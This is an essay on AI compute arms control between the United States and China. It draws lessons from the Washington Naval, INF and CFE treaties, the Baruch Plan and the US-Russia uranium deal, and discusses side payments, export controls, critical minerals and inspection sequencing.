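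The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its last three five-yearly review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document. States argued bitterly over disarmament at all three, but it was not the immediate cause of any of the failures. In May 2026, the apparent cause was American insistence on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that Russia objected in 2022 to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied, and that the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

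China's conduct also raises doubts about what a leader's cut would achieve. In 1982 China told the UN that it would join disarmament efforts if the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and halved their arsenals. Both arsenals have since shrunk by much more than half, but China has not joined, and NTI's *Three Strikes* describes its arsenal as expanding rapidly. China can answer that the United States and Russia still have far more warheads and have kept modernising them. But it now asks for drastic cuts without saying how deep they must be, so neither country knows what would be enough. A leader considering a deeper cut in compute would do well to first get its rivals to specify how large a cut would win their cooperation.

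In a more recent example, Washington reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies in May 2026 to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The sellers had to pay the US government a share of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing. By late May Nvidia had delivered none. Researchers at Fudan University describe Chinese objections to the payments and fears of tampering, but also say China wants to build up its own chip industry. Better terms might have removed the objections without making China want to depend on Nvidia.

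### What survives the realist reply

Realists hold that states respond to power and interest, and that talk of fairness mostly disguises one or the other. On this view, most countries stay in the nuclear treaty because they don't want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of “Disarmament versus Nonproliferation”*, written during the Obama administration, makes a version of this argument. It accepts that American disarmament policy may have improved the mood of treaty meetings, but finds no change in governments' stated positions, let alone their behaviour.

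Legitimacy adds little where pressure already works. Suppose a state's full cooperation is worth 20 to the leader (the numbers are invented). If pressure has an 80% chance of securing it, legitimacy could add at most 4, compared with 14 if the chance is only 30%. American restraint therefore does less to win cooperation from the Netherlands or Japan than from states over which Washington has little influence.

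The realist reply leaves most of the gain in chip control intact because that gain depends little on legitimacy. The United States has obtained Dutch and Japanese help without restraining itself, and could probably do so again. Officials who believed in the rules might still enforce them more carefully, which would help against smuggling.

More states would probably sign if the agreement limited rivals they feared, whatever they thought of the leader. Their support for penalties looks more doubtful, because Kroenig found no link between the number of American warheads and Security Council votes, and a permanent member such as China could veto penalties against itself.

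Legitimacy probably matters most for inspections. A host government can delay visits, withhold records or send inspectors to the wrong building without openly breaking an agreement, and outside pressure cannot easily stop every small obstruction. The nuclear record shows that states with a grievance can hold up stricter inspections for years, even if the grievance is partly an excuse, but it does not show that restraint would prevent obstruction. The United States could weaken such an excuse by opening its own data centres to the inspections it wants elsewhere, which would mean giving up some secrecy but no chips.

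## When have stronger states taken the deeper cut?

Three arms agreements are good tests of when a strong state will cut more than its rivals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor guide because it never set a number of warheads for the nuclear powers to give up.

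### Washington: ships afloat and ships on paper

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan all had plans for new capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. Congress had approved 16 in 1916, and American yards had finished one. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, President Harding's secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap the other 15, on which his government had already spent more than $330 million, along with 15 older battleships. He also named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped, and proposed that the three countries start no new capital ships for ten years (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*).

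We can use the proposal to separate the ships each navy had from those it was planning. The table is in thousands of tons.

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ships in service | 728 | 1,016 | 460 |
| Unfinished ships to be scrapped | 618 | 172 | 289 |
| Older ships to be scrapped | 228 | 411 | 160 |
| Ships kept | 501 | 604 | 300 |
| Cut, counting ships in service only | 31% | 40% | 35% |
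| Cut, counting unfinished ships too | 63% | 49% | 60% |

The United States offered the deepest cut if unfinished ships are counted, but the shallowest if only ships in service are. Britain had the largest fleet afloat, about 40% bigger than the American one, and would have had to scrap far more working ships. In exchange for equality with Britain, the United States would have given up mostly ships it had not finished building.

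Congress might never have paid for all of the American ships. According to U.S. Navy historians, voters in 1920 rejected President Wilson's agenda, including his proposal to add more than 50 major warships. Arms Control Wonk (2012) argues that neither the public nor Congress would have supported a vigorous build-up. Japan had eight further ships planned but not started. If it had built them while Congress stopped paying, its fleet would have come much closer in size to the American fleet than the treaty allowed.

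But some of the American ships were more than 60% complete, and Britain and Japan could not assume that Congress would abandon them. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, thinks the United States could have afforded a naval race but Japan could not, and neither could Britain after the expense of the world war. American naval advisers wanted to finish the programme and match Britain at 820,000 tons, but Hughes offered to stop at about 500,000.

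The final terms set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). The ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3. Japan had refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, so the United States finished two more of its own, which were already over 90% complete (Naval Gazing, 2018), and Britain built two new ones. The United States still cancelled 13 ships, though it turned two of the hulls into aircraft carriers.

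Japan had asked for 70% of American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables, and according to the U.S. Army they learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. The difference between 70% and the final 60% was 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, doubts that reading the cables changed much, because Hughes had a plan before the conference and hardly altered it. It probably helped him hold out for the ratio he already wanted.

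In return, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases on most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. Without stronger bases there, the American fleet would have found it harder to fight near Japan. Britain and Japan accepted similar limits. A separate treaty signed at the same conference ended the alliance between Britain and Japan, so the United States had less reason to fear fighting both navies at once.

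In 1930 the three main powers agreed in London to extend the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later, after 13 years.

### Intermediate-range missiles: the same offer, six years apart

In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of western Europe. NATO, the American-led alliance, decided in 1979 to base 572 American missiles in Europe starting in December 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its missiles of this type.

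This looked like Hughes's offer, since the United States would have given up missiles it had not yet deployed if the Soviet Union gave up missiles it already had. But the Soviet Union refused and proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft for each side, with British and French nuclear forces counted on the Western side. It walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in 1983.

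The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* describes how the Soviet position changed. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. In October 1986 the two sides agreed on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted zero worldwide, without counting the British and French forces.

| Missiles in November 1987 | United States | Soviet Union |
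| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 689 | 826 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 170 | 926 |
| Total | 859 | 1,752 |

About 85% of the Soviet surplus was in shorter-range missiles, and the United States had deployed none of these. In April 1987, Gorbachev himself had suggested eliminating them, even though this was the category in which his country was furthest ahead.

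The totals changed a little before all the missiles were destroyed. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives the final figures as 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, so the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many. Counting missiles understates the difference, because each Soviet SS-20 had three warheads and each American missile had one. But both countries could keep the nuclear material from the warheads, and the Soviet Union still had intercontinental missiles that could hit the same European cities.

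The last SS-20 was gone by May 1991. The ban lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. China had never joined it and had built many missiles of the same range, which gave the United States another reason to leave.

### Tanks in Europe: a retreat that had already begun

The CFE Treaty covered the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It set the same ceilings for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

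How unequal the cuts were depends on whose figures one uses. In 1988 NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact had about 51,500 tanks and NATO about 16,400, which meant the Pact had to remove 61% of its tanks and NATO none. In January 1989 the Pact published its own figures of about 59,500 tanks for itself and 30,700 for NATO, which meant cuts of 66% and 35%. The alliances disagreed about which tanks to include, but by either count the Pact had to remove far more.

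Much of the reduction happened before anyone signed the treaty. Gorbachev had announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe whatever NATO did. Communist governments then fell across the region, and Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed dates with Moscow for Soviet troops to leave. At the signing in November 1990, the Soviet Union declared only about 20,700 tanks in the treaty area. Its agreed share of the Pact's allowance was 13,150, so the treaty itself required it to remove about 7,500 more.

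The Soviet Union had also moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armoured vehicles beyond the Urals, where the limits did not apply. After Western governments protested, Moscow promised in 1991 to destroy about 14,500 of them.

The treaty still helped Moscow by limiting NATO's forces as the Warsaw Pact fell apart and a united Germany joined NATO. For NATO, it made the Soviet withdrawal harder to reverse and gave inspectors the right to check compliance. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 pieces of equipment. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended theirs.

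### Money, politics and fear

| | Washington | INF | CFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger side | Britain in finished ships, United States once unfinished ones are counted | Soviet Union | Warsaw Pact |
| Ceiling | 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan | Zero for both | 20,000 tanks for each alliance, with limits on four other types |
| Who cut more | Britain in finished ships, United States in unfinished ones | Soviet Union, by more than two to one | Warsaw Pact, by a wide margin |
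| Economic strain | Strong in Britain and Japan, weaker in the United States | Probably secondary | Strong |
| Political change | New president and a public tired of war | New Soviet leader | New Soviet leader and collapse of the Pact |
| Threat reduced | Anglo-Japanese alliance, for the United States | American missiles close to Soviet territory | NATO's growing advantage, for the Soviet Union |
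| In force | 1923 to 1936 | 1988 to 2019 | 1992 to 2023, without Russia from 2007 |

Economic strain matters most as an explanation where the weapons were expensive. The navy was the American government's largest single expense in 1921, and Japan's navy took the largest part of its budget. The Soviet Union's huge armies in central Europe were similarly expensive. But intermediate-range missiles were a small part of Soviet military spending, so destroying them cannot have saved much. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media attributes the Soviet cuts to Gorbachev's commitment to reform as well as the weak economy. For the missiles, I would put more weight on his commitment to reform.

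The Soviet Union rejected the zero option in 1981, when the American missiles were only a plan, and stayed away from the talks throughout 1984, when the missiles were arriving. It agreed to return in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took over, but accepted the zero option only after he had been in power for two years. Judging by this timing, the missiles probably brought the Soviet Union back to the talks, and the new leader made it willing to accept the terms. Nobody can be sure from a single case that either would have been enough alone.

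A stronger state may also find it easier to give up an advantage when it has other ways to protect itself. After both treaties, the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the United States. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its strategic forces until it had caught up with American forces. An AI cap would also leave the United States with its nuclear weapons, but this would be less reassuring to officials who thought a rival's superintelligence might make those weapons useless.

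None of these cases closely matches the position of the United States today. The Soviet Union was in decline when it took its deeper cuts. The United States in 1921 was rising, but its fleet afloat was smaller than Britain's. No state in the three cases gave up a large and growing lead in working weapons for equality. Japan, France and Italy accepted lower ceilings than the United States and Britain, but no stronger side accepted a ceiling below a weaker rival's, which would be the most demanding kind of tighter cap.

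### The conferences that failed

These three treaties are easy to find because governments signed them. A fair test has to include the times when governments tried and failed.

The naval powers discussed arms limits at The Hague in 1899 and 1907, but both conferences produced little more than a resolution that limits were desirable. Germany refused to discuss the subject at the second. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the Washington limits to smaller warships. They failed, mainly because the Americans and the British could not agree about cruisers, although they had signed the Washington treaty only five years earlier and had no serious quarrel with each other. A much larger disarmament conference in the 1930s collapsed after Germany left.

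The most useful failure is the set of negotiations that preceded the CFE Treaty. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna over reducing their troops in central Europe. The Pact had more troops and NATO wanted it to make larger cuts, but the two alliances never agreed on how many soldiers the Pact had. The imbalance and the expense were present throughout, but they did not lead to a treaty until the Soviet leadership changed.

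In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Several treaties before 1987 restricted nuclear tests or set ceilings on arsenals, but the INF Treaty, signed that year, was the first to make the superpowers reduce their nuclear weapons.

There is no agreed list of attempts from which to calculate a success rate. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control of any kind is rare because inspections reveal too much, and the stronger side cuts deeper in only a small share of the agreements that are reached. The three discussed here are the clearest large examples of the past century. Two of them came within three years of each other under the same Soviet leader, so the three are better counted as two episodes than as three independent successes.

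### What carries over to chips

Battleships and nuclear missiles have no civilian use, but AI chips do valuable civilian work every day. The CFE Treaty let states convert some tanks into bulldozers and fire engines, but this was a way to dispose of them, and no economy depended on it. Hughes faced an early version of this dual-use problem, and his proposal left naval aircraft unlimited on the grounds that navies could easily adapt them from commercial types. The final treaty limited aircraft carriers instead. Negotiators on AI might similarly leave ordinary chips alone and limit the largest training sites, which have fewer civilian substitutes.

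Private ownership of AI chips removes the main financial argument for a cut. When the United States scrapped its battleships, it saved the cost of finishing and running them. Companies pay for most AI chips, and the government taxes what they earn, so a deep cut would cost the Treasury money. The government would also have to settle with the owners, as it did with the shipyards. Ferguson gives estimates of $4 trillion to $9 trillion for AI investment over five years, and calculates that the higher figure would require about $2.7 trillion in yearly revenue. In 2026 companies were still competing to build faster, but some might welcome a limit that also bound their competitors if that revenue failed to appear.

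Obsolescence could make one sort of offer easier. The older American battleships that Hughes offered to scrap were 13 to 20 years old, and the Washington treaty let states replace a capital ship only after 20 years. If AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months and no chips wore out, then:

- chips more than 18 months old would supply only a quarter of the leader's computing power;
- cancelling the next nine months of deliveries would forgo as much computing power as the leader already had.

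A leader could therefore copy Hughes by scrapping its older chips and cancelling its largest planned data centres. The offer would look enormous compared with its plans but would leave most of its working chips in place. It might impress a rival that expected the leader to build those data centres. But Ferguson reports that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data centre projects, worth $156 billion. China could reasonably refuse to count projects that American voters were going to stop anyway, much as Japan might have discounted ships that Congress would not fund. Hughes's ships were more convincing because anyone could see them half-built in the yards. Data centres already under construction, with power lines and chip orders in place, would be better to bargain with than ones that had only been announced.

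The pace also makes it harder to keep any agreement up to date. The Washington treaty called for a conference after eight years to consider new technology. If AI capacity doubled every nine months, it would grow about 1,600-fold before such a conference met. Although battleships took years to replace, Hughes put an end to new building first among his four principles. The case for limiting production is stronger for chips, because the leader can replace them much faster.

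Capability was hard to count even when weapons were large and slow to change. The Washington negotiators had to define a ship's tonnage as its weight ready for sea but without fuel, and they let countries with older ships keep their existing measurements. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other types of ship. Naval competition then moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A limit on chips would similarly push developers towards better algorithms, which are harder to count than cruisers.

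The Soviet equipment beyond the Urals shows the risk of an agreement that covers only certain territory. American companies already own data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent them, so either state could move computing power outside an agreement that counted only chips on its own territory. Tanks beyond the Urals were at least some distance from the border they threatened, but a data centre in another country can train a model for its owner as well as one at home.

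## What could rivals give in return?

The Washington naval treaty was easier to accept because it covered more than ships. Japan settled for fewer battleships than it wanted, and the United States promised not to strengthen most of its Pacific bases. When states link issues in this way, each gives way on an issue it cares less about and gets something it values more on another. A side payment is a benefit, often on another issue, that persuades a party to accept terms it would otherwise refuse. With side payments, an agreement can be unequal on compute and still leave both states better off.

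Suppose a tighter cap leaves the leader 10 points worse off, even after counting the danger it avoids, and the follower 8 points better off (the numbers are invented). The leader would have no reason to accept a deal on compute alone. But if the follower also guarantees mineral supplies, and loses 4 by doing so while the leader gains 12, the leader ends up 2 ahead and the follower 4 ahead. If the follower instead made a concession that lost it 12 and gained the leader 4, both would be worse off than with no deal.

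The leader also has to consider how long its rivals' concessions will last. It needs time to replace scrapped chips, so it takes a risk if a rival can withdraw those concessions overnight.

### What a follower has to offer

| Offer | How the leader could check it | How quickly it could end | Worth to the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More intrusive inspections | By carrying them out | At once, but visibly | High under a low ceiling |
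| Limits on chip production | Visits to a few large factories | Slowly, if the machines are gone | Low now, higher if Chinese output grows |
| A ratio that favours the leader | Like any other ceiling | After notice, or secretly with hidden chips | A few months of lead, and some tolerance for cheating |
| Secure mineral supplies | Customs records | Within days | Considerable, but mostly outside AI |
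| Limits on military uses | Hardly at all | At once and in secret | Low |
| Help in policing other states | Seizures and shared records | Gradually and quietly | Low until China accepts a limit itself |

China could accept more inspections than it carries out. If it later expelled the inspectors, the United States would at least have a warning and would keep the records already collected. The offer becomes more valuable the more the United States cuts, because hidden chips matter most under a low cap.

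A limit on Chinese chip production would be fairly easy to check, since advanced factories are large and depend on specialised machines. But it would not give the United States much while Chinese output is so small. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks the Chinese are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that believes this will not concede much in exchange for a Chinese promise to make fewer chips. China would also ask for a matching limit on American production, which would be a much larger concession.

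A ratio could leave the leader some margin. Japan accepted five to three in battleships. By the earlier formula, the same ratio in compute gives a lead of about two and a half months, and three to one gives about five, not counting anything Chinese developers learn from American models. If the follower may keep 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, it would have to hide about 667,000 more to draw level at five to three, and 2,000,000 more at three to one. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000, so the margin at five to three looks too small.

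### Minerals that China can withhold

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for tighter American limits on chip sales. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 and has now extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027.

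The two governments have described this concession differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry's latest announcement extends the suspension of only some of them. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and are still barred from supplying the American military.

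A state that can suspend a ban for two months at a time can also reinstate it, or impose a new one to bargain with. China could make the offer more convincing by shipping several years' supply of gallium before the United States scrapped any chips, since American industry uses only small quantities.

The value of such a stockpile would fall as other countries built their own refineries, though that will take time. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals. Even so, minerals would not restore any of the United States' lead in AI. They could make up for a modest concession on compute, but probably not for a deep cut.

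### Promises about weapons and other states

On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should be involved in launching any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after their talks includes this pledge. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A state could change the software in its weapons overnight without anyone outside noticing. The pledge also applies equally to both countries, so it does not compensate the United States for giving up more than China.

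China might be able to offer more help with third countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 37 members include Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. Those three are among the five countries for which the United States introduced new chip licences in November, because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. China could press them to share customs records and admit inspectors, but at the moment that would mean asking them to cut off Chinese companies. Its help would be more believable once it had accepted a limit itself and wanted others to stay below theirs.

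### The uranium that Russia sold

The follower might be able to pay the leader to dismantle more. There is a well-known precedent for such a payment, although in that case the leader paid the follower. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, enough for about 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each. Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was useless for bombs and shipped more than 14,000 tonnes of the resulting reactor fuel to the United States. For much of the agreement's 20 years, this fuel produced about a tenth of American electricity.

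The two governments expected the uranium to cost about $12 billion. Russia eventually earned about $17 billion, or roughly $850,000 per warhead. An American company resold the fuel to power stations, so taxpayers paid little of this.

The arrangement survived several quarrels. In 1998 deliveries stalled over who would pay for the natural uranium that went into the fuel, and Congress provided $325 million to help settle it. In 2002 the two sides agreed to a price that followed the market. Both sides kept going because each shipment brought money that Russia's nuclear industry badly needed and fuel that American power stations needed. If Russia had stopped delivering, the United States would have stopped paying. American monitors could visit the plants that diluted the uranium, but they did not watch the Russians take the warheads apart.

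The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia did not want to renew the deal, because by then it could sell enrichment services to American companies on ordinary commercial terms.

Ukraine's experience in the same years shows why the form of compensation matters. Ukraine gave up the warheads it had inherited in return for reactor fuel and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. It received the fuel, but Russia broke its assurance in 2014.

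### Why it would be harder to pay for chips

Chips would involve much larger sums than the uranium deal did. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues values 16 H100-equivalents at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each. At that price, the 900,000 chips that the leader gives up in the earlier example would be worth $28 billion, more than Russia earned from the entire deal. Half of the actual American stock would be worth around $220 billion, not counting what the chips would have earned.

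Russia earned nothing from its surplus uranium until it sold it, whereas companies make money by using their AI chips. The Soviet Union had also stopped making weapons uranium before the deal, so the payments did not fund new production. Chip factories are still running, and an owner paid for old chips could spend the money on new ones.

The United States was a rich country buying from a poor one. With chips, the follower would have to pay a richer leader, and an American president worried about losing a military advantage would probably find cash a poor substitute.

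It is also unclear what the buyer would get. Dilution made Russia's bomb material safe to hand over, but if China received surplus American chips, it would gain the compute that the United States had given up. Engineers might disable the fast connections that let chips work together on a training run, leaving the chips usable for smaller jobs, but inspectors would have to make sure that nobody restored the connections.

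### Export controls as a payment from the leader

China wants American chips, and the United States already decides which ones Chinese companies may buy. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which remains the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that the US government would take 25% of the revenue, and criticises the deal as a concession to Beijing.

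Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, found no sign that Trump had won anything from China in return. The 25% comes from the companies' sales and did not require the Chinese government to change anything. The United States did get something in return in the 2025 trade truce, about six weeks before the H200 announcement. It suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and China suspended its controls on minerals.

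China has ordered few H200s, but it objected strongly to the November rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule requires a licence only for data centres that provide those companies with computing power above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so they could approve some in exchange for concessions.

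The Chinese commerce ministry said the new rule violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. A week later, it extended the suspension of the minerals ban anyway. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". A promise not to add new controls may therefore be worth more to Beijing than permission to buy H200s.

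Phillips-Robins suggests approving chips in small batches, each only after progress on something else, such as minerals. The administration had already done this in the Gulf. It promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates vast numbers of chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000. The commerce secretary had reportedly held back approvals to get the investment the Emirates had promised.

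### Narrowing the lead twice

Easing controls and capping itself would each shrink the leader's lead. The table starts from about 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, close to Epoch AI's estimate of their shares. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. The months are calculated with the earlier formula and don't account for anything Chinese developers learn from American models.

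| American policy | Ratio of compute | Lead from compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 7 to 1 | 9 months |
| Scrap half the American chips | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months |
| Sell China 2 million H200s | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months |
| Both | 1.75 to 1 | Under 3 months |

By this measure, selling China two million chips shrinks the US lead as much as scrapping seven million would. IFP thought in 2025 that China would probably buy more than two million in a year without restrictions.

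If the agreement also capped China, the chips it bought would count towards its ceiling. This would limit the damage but also make the right to buy them worth less to China. Selling many more chips could also weaken the wider system of export controls. Phillips-Robins warns that allies such as Japan and the Netherlands may wonder why they should bear the cost of restricting sales to China if Washington is relaxing its own rules. Washington might do better to promise not to tighten its controls in return for broader inspections.

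### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but there is no public sign that they have discussed limits on compute. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry used nearly the same words, as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

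Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the agreement left unclear what kind of incident would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting called for more coordination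 on AI safety but did not mention the rule. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The trade truce runs out on 10 January, and Washington has announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Minerals, tariffs and chip controls are therefore already being discussed together, which would make it easier to add compute if either government wanted to. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

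### If China sees no need to pay

China may not want to make concessions in return for American restraint if it expects to catch up without it. McGuire told a panel in the autumn that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

Suppose China values catching up at 100, staying behind at 20 and an agreement at 60 (the numbers are invented). If it thinks it has a 20% chance of catching up, carrying on without an agreement is worth 36, so it would make concessions worth up to 24 to get one. If it thinks the chance is 50%, carrying on is worth 60, the same as an agreement, so it might still sign, but only if the United States asked for nothing extra.

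China's behaviour fits this objection in some ways. Its security ministry reportedly considered asking companies that wanted H200s to explain why Huawei's chips would not meet their needs. A government desperate for compute would presumably have let them buy as many H200s as they could. But Chinese developers consistently say that a shortage of chips holds them back most, and Beijing has kept minerals flowing partly to avoid a wider fight over technology. It seems willing to give something up to avoid new restrictions. Nobody has publicly offered it a tighter American cap, so there is no evidence of what it would give up for one.

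The United States and China can trade without agreeing about who would win, but their disagreement affects what they can usefully exchange. If China expected to catch up, it would see a permanent limit on its chip production as giving up a great deal, while the United States would see the same limit as almost worthless if it expected China to fail. A shipment of gallium is worth about the same to both governments, whichever is right.

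## In what order should the obligations fall?

Two governments that agreed on the final terms of a cap could still disagree about who goes first. The leader will not want to give up chips until it has checked how many its rival has. But the rival will not want to open its data centres to inspectors until the leader has made its cuts, because a stronger state would learn from the inspections what the rival has and where to strike.

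| Order | Who takes the first risk | What that state loses if the other side then stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification first | Follower | Secrecy about its sites, permanently |
| Leader cuts first | Leader | The chips, or the time it takes to switch them on again |
| Matched stages | Each in turn | Only its latest step |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments might be much more willing to agree on rules they can reliably verify. This favours putting verification first, although the best-known attempt to do so failed.

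### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give up the atomic bomb. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once this system was working.

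Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and a committee would work out the controls.

Only the United States had bombs, probably about ten. Gromyko's sequence would have required it to destroy them with no way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have let foreigners survey its uranium while the Americans kept their bombs, with no date set for giving them up. The commission approved the American proposal in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

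A better order might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. In 1948 the Soviet Union suggested that the ban and the controls take effect together, but the two sides still could not agree, because Moscow would not accept international ownership or give up its veto.

### The reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

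Gorbachev replied eight days later, promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, to remove short-range weapons from ships, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. By mid-1992 the American weapons had left their foreign land bases and ships, and the Soviet ones had left the other republics for Russia. The START treaty on long-range weapons, by comparison, had taken nine years to negotiate.

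Neither side had a right to inspect the other. Each could probably see the other's bombers come off alert, but neither could count the warheads the other dismantled. Western estimates of the original Soviet stock ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so nobody outside Russia could say what share it had dismantled.

Bush did not risk much. The Soviet army was already leaving eastern Europe, so the American artillery shells had few targets left. A failed coup in Moscow that August had also made him worry about who controlled the Soviet warheads. The United States was the stronger state by then, but the Soviet Union had more of these particular weapons. The exchange shows that a leader can get a quick response by moving first with weapons it no longer needs, but it is much weaker evidence about chips that earn money and keep the leader ahead.

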